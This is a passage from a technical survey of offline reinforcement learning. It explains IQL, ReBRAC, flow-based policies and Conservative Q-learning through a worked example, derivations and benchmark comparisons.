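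In the worked log, A, B and C have estimated values of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95 and make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the records. At $\tau=0.9$, the upward and downward pulls balance when

$$0.9\,\big[0.08(0.60-V)+0.02(0.95-V)\big]=0.1\times0.90\,(V-0.50),$$

which gives $V=0.585$. Other levels give:

| $\tau$ | $V$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.517 |
| 0.7 | 0.535 |
| 0.9 | 0.585 |
| 0.99 | 0.804 |
| approaching 1 | 0.95 |

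The network's guess of 1.2 for D is never used in the calculation. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest value among the actions that the behavior policy sometimes takes. Batch-constrained Q-learning aims for the same value, which in this log would be C's lucky 0.95. A lower $\tau$ reduces a rare action's influence on $V$, whether its high value is real or due to chance.

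IQL has two losses because outcomes, like actions, can be random. An expectile taken directly over $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ would also give high values to actions that happened to lead to a good state once. The ordinary squared error in $L_Q$ averages over those outcomes before the other loss takes the expectile.

IQL then derives a policy by weighted imitation, maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}\,\log\pi(a|s)\right].$$

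With a few discrete actions, IQL's solution is the KL-penalized policy from the previous section, which takes C too often in the worked log. IQL therefore still keeps its policy close to the logged data, but the policy does not affect the values.

Across six AntMaze logs, IQL averaged 63.0, CQL 50.6, TD3+BC 27.3 and the one-step method 20.9. On nine locomotion logs, all four scored between 75 and 78. The mazes require stitching, while many of the locomotion logs contain nearly optimal trajectories. The researchers used $\tau=0.9$ for the mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. The best $\tau$ depends on the task and the log, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still describes choosing it without access to the environment as a key challenge.

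### How much design and tuning account for

By 2023, new algorithms often beat TD3+BC while also using deeper networks and other small changes. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave TD3+BC the same changes and called the result ReBRAC. Its actor maximizes $Q(s,\pi(s))-\beta_1(\pi(s)-a)^2$, with Q-values rescaled as before. Its critic's target is

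$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\bar Q(s',a')-\beta_2\,(a'-\hat a')^2\Big],$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\hat a'$ is the logged one. BRAC used one strength for both penalties, while ReBRAC tunes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ separately. It also adds a third hidden layer to both networks and layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, to the critic. Training uses larger batches of data for locomotion and a discount factor of 0.999 for AntMaze.

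Tarasov and colleagues then removed these changes one at a time. The last column shows the "Adroit" tasks, in which a simulated hand handles objects:

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, original settings | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| Without the critic's penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| Without the extra layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 |
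| Without layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| Without the actor's penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The actor's behavior-cloning penalty is essential, but much of the progress since TD3+BC came from other changes. Tuning alone raised TD3+BC's locomotion score by 8 points, about half the gap to ReBRAC. In the mazes, the network design and the discount factor accounted for most of the gap. Layer normalization may protect against extrapolation error directly, since Tarasov and colleagues cite a parallel study in which it helped prevent extreme value estimates. The critic's penalty hardly mattered, although Wu and colleagues had found it slightly helpful.

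The standard discount factor of 0.99 cut the AntMaze score from 75.3 to 21.0. It multiplies a reward 500 steps away by 0.007, compared with 0.61 for a factor of 0.999, so the goal adds very little to the estimated value of states near the start of a long maze.

ReBRAC's lead also depends on trying several policies in the simulator. With a single randomly chosen setting, its expected score was 62.0 on locomotion and 44.1 on the hand tasks, below IQL's 65.0 and 53.1. It beat IQL in all three domains only when three or more policies were tried. IQL could be the better choice outside the mazes for someone who can't test policies first.

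### Policies that can represent several habits

ReBRAC keeps TD3+BC's squared difference, so it would also pull the drivers' policy toward the obstacle. A flow policy avoids this by learning to turn random noise into logged actions. Training takes a logged action $a$, a random noise vector $\epsilon$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them into a point $x_t=(1-t)\epsilon+ta$. A network $v$ learns the velocity that leads from the noise to the action:

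$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|v(s,t,x_t)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2\Big].$$

To produce an action, the policy starts from newly sampled noise and follows the velocity in small steps. Some starting points lead to actions near −0.8 and others to actions near 0.8, so the model can represent both habits. Diffusion policies also generate actions from noise over many steps.

Park and colleagues introduced Flow Q-learning in 2025. It trains a flow policy as the clone, along with a second network $\pi(s,\epsilon)$ that turns noise into an action in one step. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, give the second network's loss as

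$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-Q\big(s,\pi(s,\epsilon)\big)+\alpha\,\big\|\pi(s,\epsilon)-a_{\text{flow}}(s,\epsilon)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $a_{\text{flow}}$ is the flow's action from the same noise. This resembles TD3+BC with the flow's action in place of the logged one. If some noise leads the flow to steer left, the imitation term pulls the one-step policy left for that noise, and never toward the mean of the two habits.

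Training a separate one-step network avoids computing gradients through every step of the flow. *Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on two-dimensional actions arranged in spirals. Computing gradients through the whole flow reproduced the spirals under a strong anchor but became unstable under a weak one. Flow Q-learning was more stable, but its one-step policy could not reproduce the spirals.

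Their alternative, Q-Flow, learns a value for half-formed actions. The flow is deterministic, so each point $x_t$ ends at one particular action, and Q-Flow trains $V(s,x_t,t)$ to predict that action's Q-value. It then changes the flow's training target to

$$(a-\epsilon)+\frac1\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}V(s,x_t,t).$$

The first part imitates the logged actions, and the second shifts the path toward actions with higher estimated values. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the data.

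Lee and colleagues instead reduce the computation needed. Their method, FAN, runs the flow network once per update to compute its imitation penalty. Its critic models the spread of possible returns from a single noise sample and uses IQL's asymmetric loss with a level of 0.9. Training took at most a fifth as long as with earlier methods that model this spread.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without a flow. Building on a method called DriftQL, they generate several candidate actions for a state in one step. Each candidate moves toward the logged action and away from the other candidates, which keeps them varied. The movement of candidate $i$ simplifies to

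$$a-\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $a$ is the logged action, $x_j$ are the other candidates, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. DriftQL gives nearer candidates more weight. The new method, VRQL, also gives more weight to candidates with lower estimated values. Suppose the logged action is 0.2 and the other candidates are −0.4 and 0.4. With equal weights, the movement is 0.2. If the candidate at −0.4 has a low value and gets 75% of the weight, the movement rises to 0.4, further from the bad action. The actor's loss adds this drift term to the usual goal of maximizing $Q$.

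### Scores on OGBench and what limits them

OGBench is a newer suite of simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks. Hao and colleagues report success rates, in percent, for ten groups of five tasks, taking the scores of the earlier methods from other papers:

| Tasks | IQL | Flow Q-learning | Q-Flow | VRQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 53 | 79 | 88 | 97 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 4 | 9 | 40 | 74 |
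| Humanoid, medium maze | 33 | 58 | 83 | 88 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Four-legged robot, soccer | 8 | 60 | 55 | 71 |
| Moving one cube | 83 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Moving two cubes | 6 | 29 | 36 | 58 |
| Scene with several objects | 28 | 56 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 9 | 30 | 49 | 54 |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 7 | 17 | 30 | 32 |
| Average | 23 | 44 | 54 | 66 |

On six AntMaze datasets from D4RL, VRQL scored 90, Flow Q-learning 84 and IQL 57. Progress on OGBench has been fast, but no method in the table succeeds in more than 8% of attempts in the humanoid's large maze.

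Results on the larger tasks suggest that horizon length is a major limit. The humanoid's score falls from 88 in the medium maze to 8 in the large one. A longer route requires more backups in a row, each with its own errors, and ReBRAC's results show how much the discount factor matters over long distances. But a larger maze also has more places that the log may cover poorly, so these scores can't separate the effect of horizon length from that of poor coverage.

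Better value estimates may not be enough, because the policy also has to make good use of them. This step is called policy extraction. Park and colleagues (2024), cited by both Choi and colleagues and Doo and colleagues, found that the extraction rule can strongly affect results even when the values stay the same, and that following the critic's gradient beats weighted imitation. But Choi and colleagues found exceptions on two expert logs with IQL's critic, where weighted imitation kept its high returns at a setting that made the gradient-based rule fail. However, the same setting may not let both rules move the policy equally far from the data.

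A policy must also act sensibly in states missing from the log. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that failures to do so caused the bad episodes in their tests. Accurate values for the logged states would not prevent these failures, because the policy network still has to generalize to new states.

### Does the imitation term cap performance?

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the imitation term limits what these methods can achieve. Its theorem states that if the logged action is not the best one, a policy trained with TD3+BC's loss is strictly worse than optimal for any finite $\lambda$. The critic's gradient is zero at the best action, but the imitation term still pulls the policy toward the logged action, so training can't settle on the best one.

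In the accompanying example, an action $a$ is a point in the plane with value $-\|a\|^2$, so the best action is (0, 0). The logged actions are centered on (2, 2). With $\lambda=1$, the policy that maximizes TD3+BC's objective chooses (1, 1), which has value −2, compared with −8 for the action at the center of the log and 0 for the best action.

The theorem's cap disappears if the mean logged action is the best one, because the squared difference pulls the policy toward that mean. There may also be no cap if the best action lies at the edge of the permitted range, where the critic can push the policy toward the boundary harder than the imitation term pulls it back. More importantly, the theorem's comparison is with a policy with access to the true values. A real critic makes errors, and the pull that causes the cap also protects the policy from them.

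The proposed remedy, proximal action replacement (PAR), starts halfway through training. For each record, it compares the logged action with the action of a slowly updated copy of the policy. If the copy's action lies more nearly in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises, it replaces the logged action in the imitation term, with weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|Q(s,\hat a)-V(s)|}{\kappa\,\sigma(s)}\right).$$

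Here $\hat a$ is the replacement, $V(s)$ and $\sigma(s)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logged actions' estimated values, and $\kappa$ is a setting. With $\kappa=0.5$, a replacement whose estimated value is one standard deviation from the mean has a weight of 0.14, and at two standard deviations the weight falls to 0.02. Replacements whose estimated values look too good therefore have little effect on the policy.

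PAR raised TD3+BC's average on nine locomotion logs from 75.3 to 87.7, and IQL's average on four AntMaze logs from 57.1 to 70.8. Averaged over the methods tested, the locomotion gains were largest on medium-replay logs and smallest on medium-expert logs, as one would expect if poor logged actions cause the cap. When PAR was used without the weight, TD3+BC's average was 74.3, slightly below the 75.3 it scored without PAR.

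ReBRAC's scores on the same nine logs average 88.5, even though it imitates the logged actions throughout training, so these gains don't show that the cap was the main obstacle. However, ReBRAC needed separate tuning for each log, while PAR kept TD3+BC's standard settings and chose $\kappa$ by log type.

Han and colleagues adjust the form of the anchor automatically. Their policy is proportional to

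$$e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\,\beta(a|s)^{\lambda/\alpha},$$

where $\beta$ is a cloned policy. At $\lambda=0$ only the clone's support matters, at $\lambda=\alpha$ the result is the KL-penalized policy, and larger values favor common actions more strongly. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's actions become too improbable under the clone and lowers it when there is room to spare. In the worked log with $\alpha=0.2$, the policy's true value is 0.201 at $\lambda=0$, 0.449 at $\lambda=0.2$ and 0.499 at $\lambda=0.4$. Adjusting $\lambda$ can therefore limit the damage from C's lucky rewards, but it doesn't lead the policy to B. The user also still has to choose how improbable is too improbable.

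Choi and colleagues instead train a chain of policies. The first stays close to the logged actions, each later one stays close to the policy before it, and only the last is deployed. On nine locomotion logs, ordinary TD3+BC did best on average with $\alpha=3$. With weaker regularization, equivalent to an $\alpha$ above 3 and up to 20, TD3+BC averaged 41.9, while a chain of four policies with the same total allowance for deviation averaged 79.9. With stronger regularization the difference was small, 66.6 compared with 69.1. The chain's main advantage is therefore that it is less sensitive to a badly chosen regularization strength, which is valuable when nobody can tune that strength in the environment.

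Moving the anchor does not explain this advantage, because the average was 0.73 points higher when Choi and colleagues anchored all the later policies to the first one in a control experiment. A likelier explanation is that only the first policy supplies the next actions for the critic's backups. In a separate test, this policy stayed closer to the logged next actions than TD3+BC's policy did, while the last policy in the chain moved further away. One-step improvement and IQL also learn values from actions in or near the log and leave larger changes to the final policy. Choi and colleagues did not test whether the chain's critic was more accurate.

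## Conservative Q-learning (CQL)

Most of the methods described so far keep the policy near the log without correcting the critic's usual errors. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the critic instead. It lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the log, and the actor then maximizes those estimates with no further restriction. CQL doesn't require cloning the behavior policy, and adding it to soft actor-critic takes about 20 lines of code.

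### Building the loss

An ordinary critic minimizes its squared error on logged transitions. The first version of CQL adds a term that pushes down the values of actions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, normally the policy under evaluation:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y$ is the usual backup target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic is a table with one entry per state-action pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

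$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\beta(a|s)},$$

where $\hat\beta(a|s)$ is the fraction of logged decisions in state $s$ that took action $a$. No estimate rises, and the biggest reductions go to actions that $\mu$ takes often and the log rarely contains. Leaving sampling error aside, every Q-value therefore ends up at or below its true value.

This is more pessimism than necessary, because evaluating a policy only requires its average value in each state. The second version also pushes up the values of logged actions, replacing the first term with

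$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

With $\mu=\pi$, CQL subtracts $\alpha(\pi/\hat\beta-1)$ from the target. This term is negative for actions that the policy takes less often than the behavior policy did, so subtracting it raises their values.

Suppose the worked log were accurate, so that C averaged 0.10, and the critic evaluated a policy that takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. With $\alpha=0.1$, the estimates are:

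| | True value | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.411 | 0.511 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.400 | −0.300 |
| The policy | 0.470 | 0.336 | 0.436 |

In the second version, A's estimate is slightly too high, so the method no longer bounds every Q-value from below. The policy's value is still too low, because its average deduction is

$$\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\beta(a)}-1\Big)=\alpha\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\hat\beta(a))^2}{\hat\beta(a)},$$

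which is never negative. Kumar and colleagues prove that pushing up the values of actions from any distribution other than the behavior policy would lose this guarantee for some policies.

When the values are stored in a table, the second version adds the same amount to every action's value, so both versions rank the actions identically. With neural networks, the extra term can matter a lot. Removing it cut the average return on a medium-quality Hopper log from 1,866 to 1,028, but made almost no difference on the medium-expert log (3,628 and 3,610).

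The policy changes throughout training, and evaluating each new one fully would be slow. Kumar and colleagues instead let $\mu$ be the distribution that maximizes the current Q-values plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. That distribution is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting it gives the form used in practice:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

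The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so it pushes down hardest on the critic's highest current estimates. With the original estimates in the worked log (0.50, 0.60, 0.95 and 1.2), $\mu$ gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.18, 0.19, 0.28 and 0.35. Subtracting the logged frequencies shows how strongly the penalty pushes each value down or up. It pushes D down by 0.35, C by 0.26 and B by 0.11, and pushes A up by 0.72. D's estimate gets the strongest downward push although D never appears in the log. B, the best action, also loses value because it is rare in the log.

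With continuous actions, the algorithm estimates the sum from ten uniformly random actions and ten from the current policy. The estimate becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions. On a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, a variant that builds $\mu$ around the previous policy trained more stably.

### What the lower bounds assume

The main proofs cover tabular problems in which every action appears in the log at every logged state. They need this full coverage because, without records of action D, the squared error doesn't limit how low D's value can go, and the loss keeps falling as that value goes to minus infinity. A referee pointed out in the published NeurIPS reviews of Kumar and colleagues' paper that continuous problems always have unlogged actions. There, only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values can stop the fall. CQL thus avoids errors in a cloned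 policy but depends more on how the critic generalizes.

The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error. For the second version, a sufficient condition is

$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{s}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}\;\max_s\frac{1}{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\hat\beta)(s)},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $C$ depends on the noise and the desired confidence. Suppose $C=1$, rewards are at most 1, $\gamma=0.99$, the log visits each state 100 times, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.114. Then $\alpha$ has to exceed 88, when no return can exceed 100.

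Two of the referees objected that such values were too large to be useful. One added that the required $\alpha$ becomes infinite as the policy approaches the behavior policy. That referee later raised the paper's score from 3 to 6, but noted that the authors' reply had not addressed this point.

When the policy is also learning, it has to change slowly, because the penalty applies to the distribution $\mu$ and the actor may already have moved away from $\mu$. The theorem requires the chi-squared divergence of $\mu$ to be at least $\varepsilon$ times the largest ratio $\mu/\hat\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the total variation distance between $\mu$ and the next policy. If $\mu$ takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.336 and the largest ratio is 5, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.067. Kumar and colleagues cite this result to explain why they set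 the actor's learning rate to one-tenth of the critic's.

Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to critics that are linear in a fixed set of features. The penalty must also offset any overestimation that arises because the features cannot represent the true values. For neural networks, the proof treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, an approximation that theory justifies for very wide networks and very small steps, and it allows only one gradient step per round. The result also holds only on average over the logged states. They left a rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks to future work.

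Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give the first analysis of how much data CQL needs outside the tabular case. They also prove that good estimates of the optimal Q-function may not be enough to choose a good policy. In their counterexample, the log covers the optimal policy well, and the learner has only four candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct. The best first action leads to the better of two large groups of states. The immediate rewards hardly differ, and the log consists of separate transitions in which the same intermediate state almost never appears twice, so the learner needs a huge amount of data to connect the first action to the final reward. Extra conditions, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the rest, make learning feasible.

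### The equivalent chi-squared penalty

For a fixed policy, the second version of CQL gives the same values as ordinary evaluation with each reward reduced by $\alpha(\pi/\hat\beta-1)$. Averaged over the policy's actions, this reduction is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence, as Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The policy with the highest CQL value therefore maximizes

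$$J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_{\hat M}}\Big[\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\hat\beta)(s)\Big],$$

where $J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the policy's return in the environment $\hat M$ estimated from the log, and $d^\pi_{\hat M}$ is the distribution of states that it visits there. This is the objective of BRAC's value penalty with chi-squared as the distance. CQL therefore anchors the policy to the log even though it never restricts the actor. The match is exact only in the tabular case with $\mu=\pi$, so it is approximate for the log-sum-exp version.

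For the worked log, let $q(a)$ be the logged mean reward of each action. The problem is to maximize

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,q(a)-\alpha\Big(\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\hat\beta(a)}-1\Big)$$

over probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, $q(a)-2\alpha\,\pi(a)/\hat\beta(a)$ has the same value, $\lambda$, for every action that the policy takes, so $\pi(a)=\hat\beta(a)\,(q(a)-\lambda)/(2\alpha)$. Adding these probabilities up gives $\lambda=\bar q-2\alpha$, where $\bar q=0.517$ is the average reward in the log. Therefore

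$$\pi(a)=\hat\beta(a)\Big(1+\frac{q(a)-\bar q}{2\alpha}\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the probabilities are:

- A: $0.90\times(1-0.017/0.2)=0.824$
- B: $0.08\times(1+0.083/0.2)=0.113$
- C: $0.02\times(1+0.433/0.2)=0.063$
- D: $0$, because any use of D makes the divergence infinite

The policy's true value is $0.824\times0.50+0.113\times0.60+0.063\times0.10=0.486$, compared with 0.500 for the behavior policy. No other penalty strength makes the policy better than the behavior policy. While the policy still uses A, its true value is $0.500-0.0014/\alpha$. If the penalty is too weak for that, the policy chooses C even more often.

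The damage is smaller than with a KL penalty because each action's probability changes linearly with its estimated advantage under chi-squared and exponentially under KL. For small changes, chi-squared is about twice KL, so the fair comparison is KL with $\alpha=0.2$, which gave C a probability of 16% and the policy a value of 0.449.

An actor trained in alternation with the critic can change the action probabilities more than this formula does, because each step treats the critic as fixed and does not account for how taking C more often will increase C's penalty. Alternating training can settle only where all the actions in use have the same penalized value. In the worked log, settling there doubles every change in probability, which gives C a probability of 11% and lowers the true value to 0.472.

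The lower bound can fail, as it does on the worked log. At $\alpha=0.1$, the policy's estimated value is 0.540, or 0.528 after subtracting the penalty, but its true value is 0.486. Increasing $\alpha$ does not fix this, because it also moves the policy toward the behavior policy, which shrinks the divergence. For this log, no value of $\alpha$ makes the penalized value of the best policy a lower bound. The guarantee for a fixed policy does not automatically hold for a policy that the algorithm chooses using the same data.

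Like BRAC's penalty, CQL's does not weaken as records accumulate. On the log of 100,000 decisions with $\alpha=0.1$, the policy would stop taking C, but it would take B only 12% of the time and earn 0.512. The theory allows $\alpha$ to shrink as data accumulate, and Kumar and colleagues describe a version that divides each action's penalty by the number of records of that action. If that version matched $\alpha=0.1$ on the log of 100 decisions, it would act like $\alpha=0.0001$ on the log of 100,000, and the policy would always take B.

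### Safe improvement compared with SPIBB

Kumar and colleagues added a safe-improvement theorem after the referees criticized the original analysis. With high probability, the policy that maximizes the chi-squared objective is at most $\zeta$ worse than $\hat\beta$, where

$$\zeta=2\Big(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_{\hat M}}\bigg[\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|}{n(s)}}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\hat\beta)(s)+1}\,\bigg]-\Big[J(\pi,\hat M)-J(\hat\beta,\hat M)\Big].$$

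The constants $C_r$ and $C_T$ measure the sampling error in rewards and transitions. As in SPIBB's theorem, the bound is an error term minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts. In both bounds, the error term scales inversely with the square root of the amount of data and grows with the square of the horizon, if the largest possible return also grows with the horizon.

The SPIBB and CQL theorems treat rare actions differently. SPIBB's error term depends on its count threshold. CQL has no threshold, so its bound depends on the number of visits to the state, and rare actions affect it through the divergence. In the worked log, "always C" has a divergence of 49, so its error term is about seven times as large as that of a policy identical to $\hat\beta$. Unlike SPIBB with a threshold of 5, CQL can still choose C if C's estimated reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

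CQL's bound is also too loose to be informative here. For rewards between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence across four actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a $C_r$ of about 1.6. The policy with $\alpha=0.1$ then has a $\zeta$ of about 0.65, which is more than the behavior policy's entire value of 0.500, although the policy's actual loss is 0.014. The bound is also relative to the cloned policy $\hat\beta$, so a guarantee relative to the true behavior policy would need an additional term for cloning error, like the one Simão and colleagues derived.

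### Results on robots, mazes and Atari

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with cloning, BEAR, both versions of BRAC and plain soft actor-critic on D4RL. Its advantage depended heavily on whether the log came from one policy or several. On nine locomotion logs from single policies, CQL averaged 67.0, and the best earlier result on each log averaged 63.1. On nine logs that combined policies, the averages were 76.4 and 36.0. (In the mixed group, the earlier methods have exactly the same scores on two different Walker2d logs, which suggests a copying error.)

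| Log | Best earlier score | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 111.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| AntMaze, medium ("play") | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, medium ("diverse") | 8.0 | 53.7 |
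| AntMaze, large ("play") | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| AntMaze, large ("diverse") | 0.0 | 14.9 |

The earlier methods almost never reached the goal in the medium and large mazes, which require stitching. On the smallest maze, CQL scored 74.0 and BEAR 73.0. CQL also beat cloning on three kitchen tasks for a robot arm, scoring 43.8, 49.8 and 51.0 against 33.8, 33.8 and 47.5. Results on the hand tasks were less consistent. On the pen-turning task, the better CQL variant scored 55.8 and cloning 34.4 when the data came from human demonstrations, but cloning scored 56.9 and CQL 40.3 when the data combined demonstrations with a clone's behavior.

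For Atari, the researchers used small samples of the logs collected by Agarwal and colleagues. With 1% of the data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two standard offline methods, and 61.1 on Breakout, compared with 11.0. With 10% of the data, CQL led on three of the five games but trailed on Seaquest (3,674 against 3,937) and Asterix (156 against 189). The researchers used $\alpha=4$ with 1% of the data and $\alpha=1$ with 10%, which fits the theory's prediction that less data requires a stronger penalty.

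They also checked whether the learned values really were lower bounds, by subtracting each policy's actual discounted return from its predicted value:

| Hopper log | CQL | CQL without the push-up | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two CQL versions underestimated in every case, and the push-up term brought the estimates closer to the truth, as the theory predicts. Taking the lowest of 20 critics' estimates did not prevent enormous overestimates. These results are good evidence that the penalty achieves its main purpose of preventing overestimation, though they cover only three logs for one robot and compare averages over states.

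Another test compared the value of logged actions with the highest value among randomly chosen ones. Although BEAR constrains the policy, its critic gave the best random action a higher value than the logged one on the expert Hopper log, and the gap grew until BEAR's performance declined. With CQL, the logged action usually had the higher value.

### Later re-runs and the choice of penalty

All of CQL's D4RL scores were averages over four training runs with no measure of spread, and one referee called this method of comparison flawed. Other researchers later obtained noticeably different scores. Fujimoto and Gu, whose locomotion scores were lower, used the paper's settings with a fixed $\alpha$ because they found that the default settings in CQL's public code performed poorly. Kumar and colleagues had adjusted $\alpha$ automatically for their D4RL scores, so the two sets of results are not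 directly comparable.

Other re-runs produced higher scores than the original paper. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reported 34 and 25 for CQL on the two large-maze logs, compared with 15.8 and 14.9 in the original. D4RL also changed. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues announced updated results for the second version of its environments, with code to reproduce them, on the project page for *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline RL*. These differences make CQL scores hard to compare across papers. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) tried to make comparisons easier by publishing single-file implementations of the main algorithms with benchmark results.

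The penalty strength $\alpha$ varies widely in practice. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) tuned it separately for each dataset of robots controlled from camera images. For one running robot, the best values ranged from 0.5 on random data to 20 on expert data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed $\alpha$.

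Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult partly because the penalty is linear in Q while the critic's error is squared. In the formula for the worked log, multiplying every reward by 10 requires a tenfold increase in $\alpha$ to produce the same policy. A value that suits one task can therefore be far too weak or too strong for another, even if the logs cover both equally well.

The automatic version raises $\alpha$ when the gap between the pushed-down values and the logged ones exceeds a budget $\tau$, and lowers it when the gap is smaller. It worked much better than a fixed $\alpha=5$ in the medium maze, raising the success rate on one log from 21% to 53%. But the user still has to choose $\tau$. At $\tau=2$, $\alpha$ sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell to around minus one million. At $\tau=10$, some Q-values on human demonstrations rose above one million, while $\tau=5$ kept them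 from growing that large. Kumar and colleagues chose $\tau$ from the predicted values alone, without running policies in the simulator. A hospital could do the same to rule out absurd settings, but a setting that gives plausible values may still produce a bad policy.

### Excessive pessimism and calibration

Too strong a penalty can make CQL undervalue good actions as well as bad ones. Zhang, Shao and colleagues trained CQL on logs of a million records that mixed random and expert data, and its performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. They attribute the drop to the scarcity of useful records and to overly pessimistic value estimates. The experiment does not separate these two causes, since any method has less to learn from when there are fewer expert records.

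One proposed change to CQL penalizes only the part of a divergence that exceeds a tolerance $\Delta$, and gives rare records more weight in training. This preserves a lower bound when $\alpha$ is large enough and makes it tighter. However, the tolerance applies equally to good and bad deviations. In the worked log, it would give more extra freedom to C than to B.

Very low value estimates cause a separate problem when an agent continues learning online. Suppose the offline policy's usual action is worth 10, but CQL estimates −30. If the agent tries a poor action and corrects its estimate to the true value of 2, the poor action now looks much better than the good one, and the policy switches to it. Nakamoto and colleagues saw this "unlearning" in practice when CQL's performance dropped at the start of online training and recovered only as its Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

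Their method, Cal-QL, requires the learned value of the policy to be at least the value of a reference policy, usually the behavior policy. They call such values calibrated. The method replaces the push-down term with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big)\Big],$$

where $V^{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ is the reference policy's value, which the algorithm can estimate from the returns that followed state $s$ in the log. Once an action's value falls below this level, the penalty stops pushing it down.

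Across 11 tasks, online training raised CQL's average score from 42 to 71, Cal-QL's from 44 to 90, and IQL's from 50 to 69. On one pen task, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. CQL and Cal-QL had nearly the same average before online training, so calibration mainly helps agents that will go on to collect new data. Calibration also mattered most for narrow logs. On a varied maze log, CQL's values were already high enough that Cal-QL's calibration rule almost never applied.

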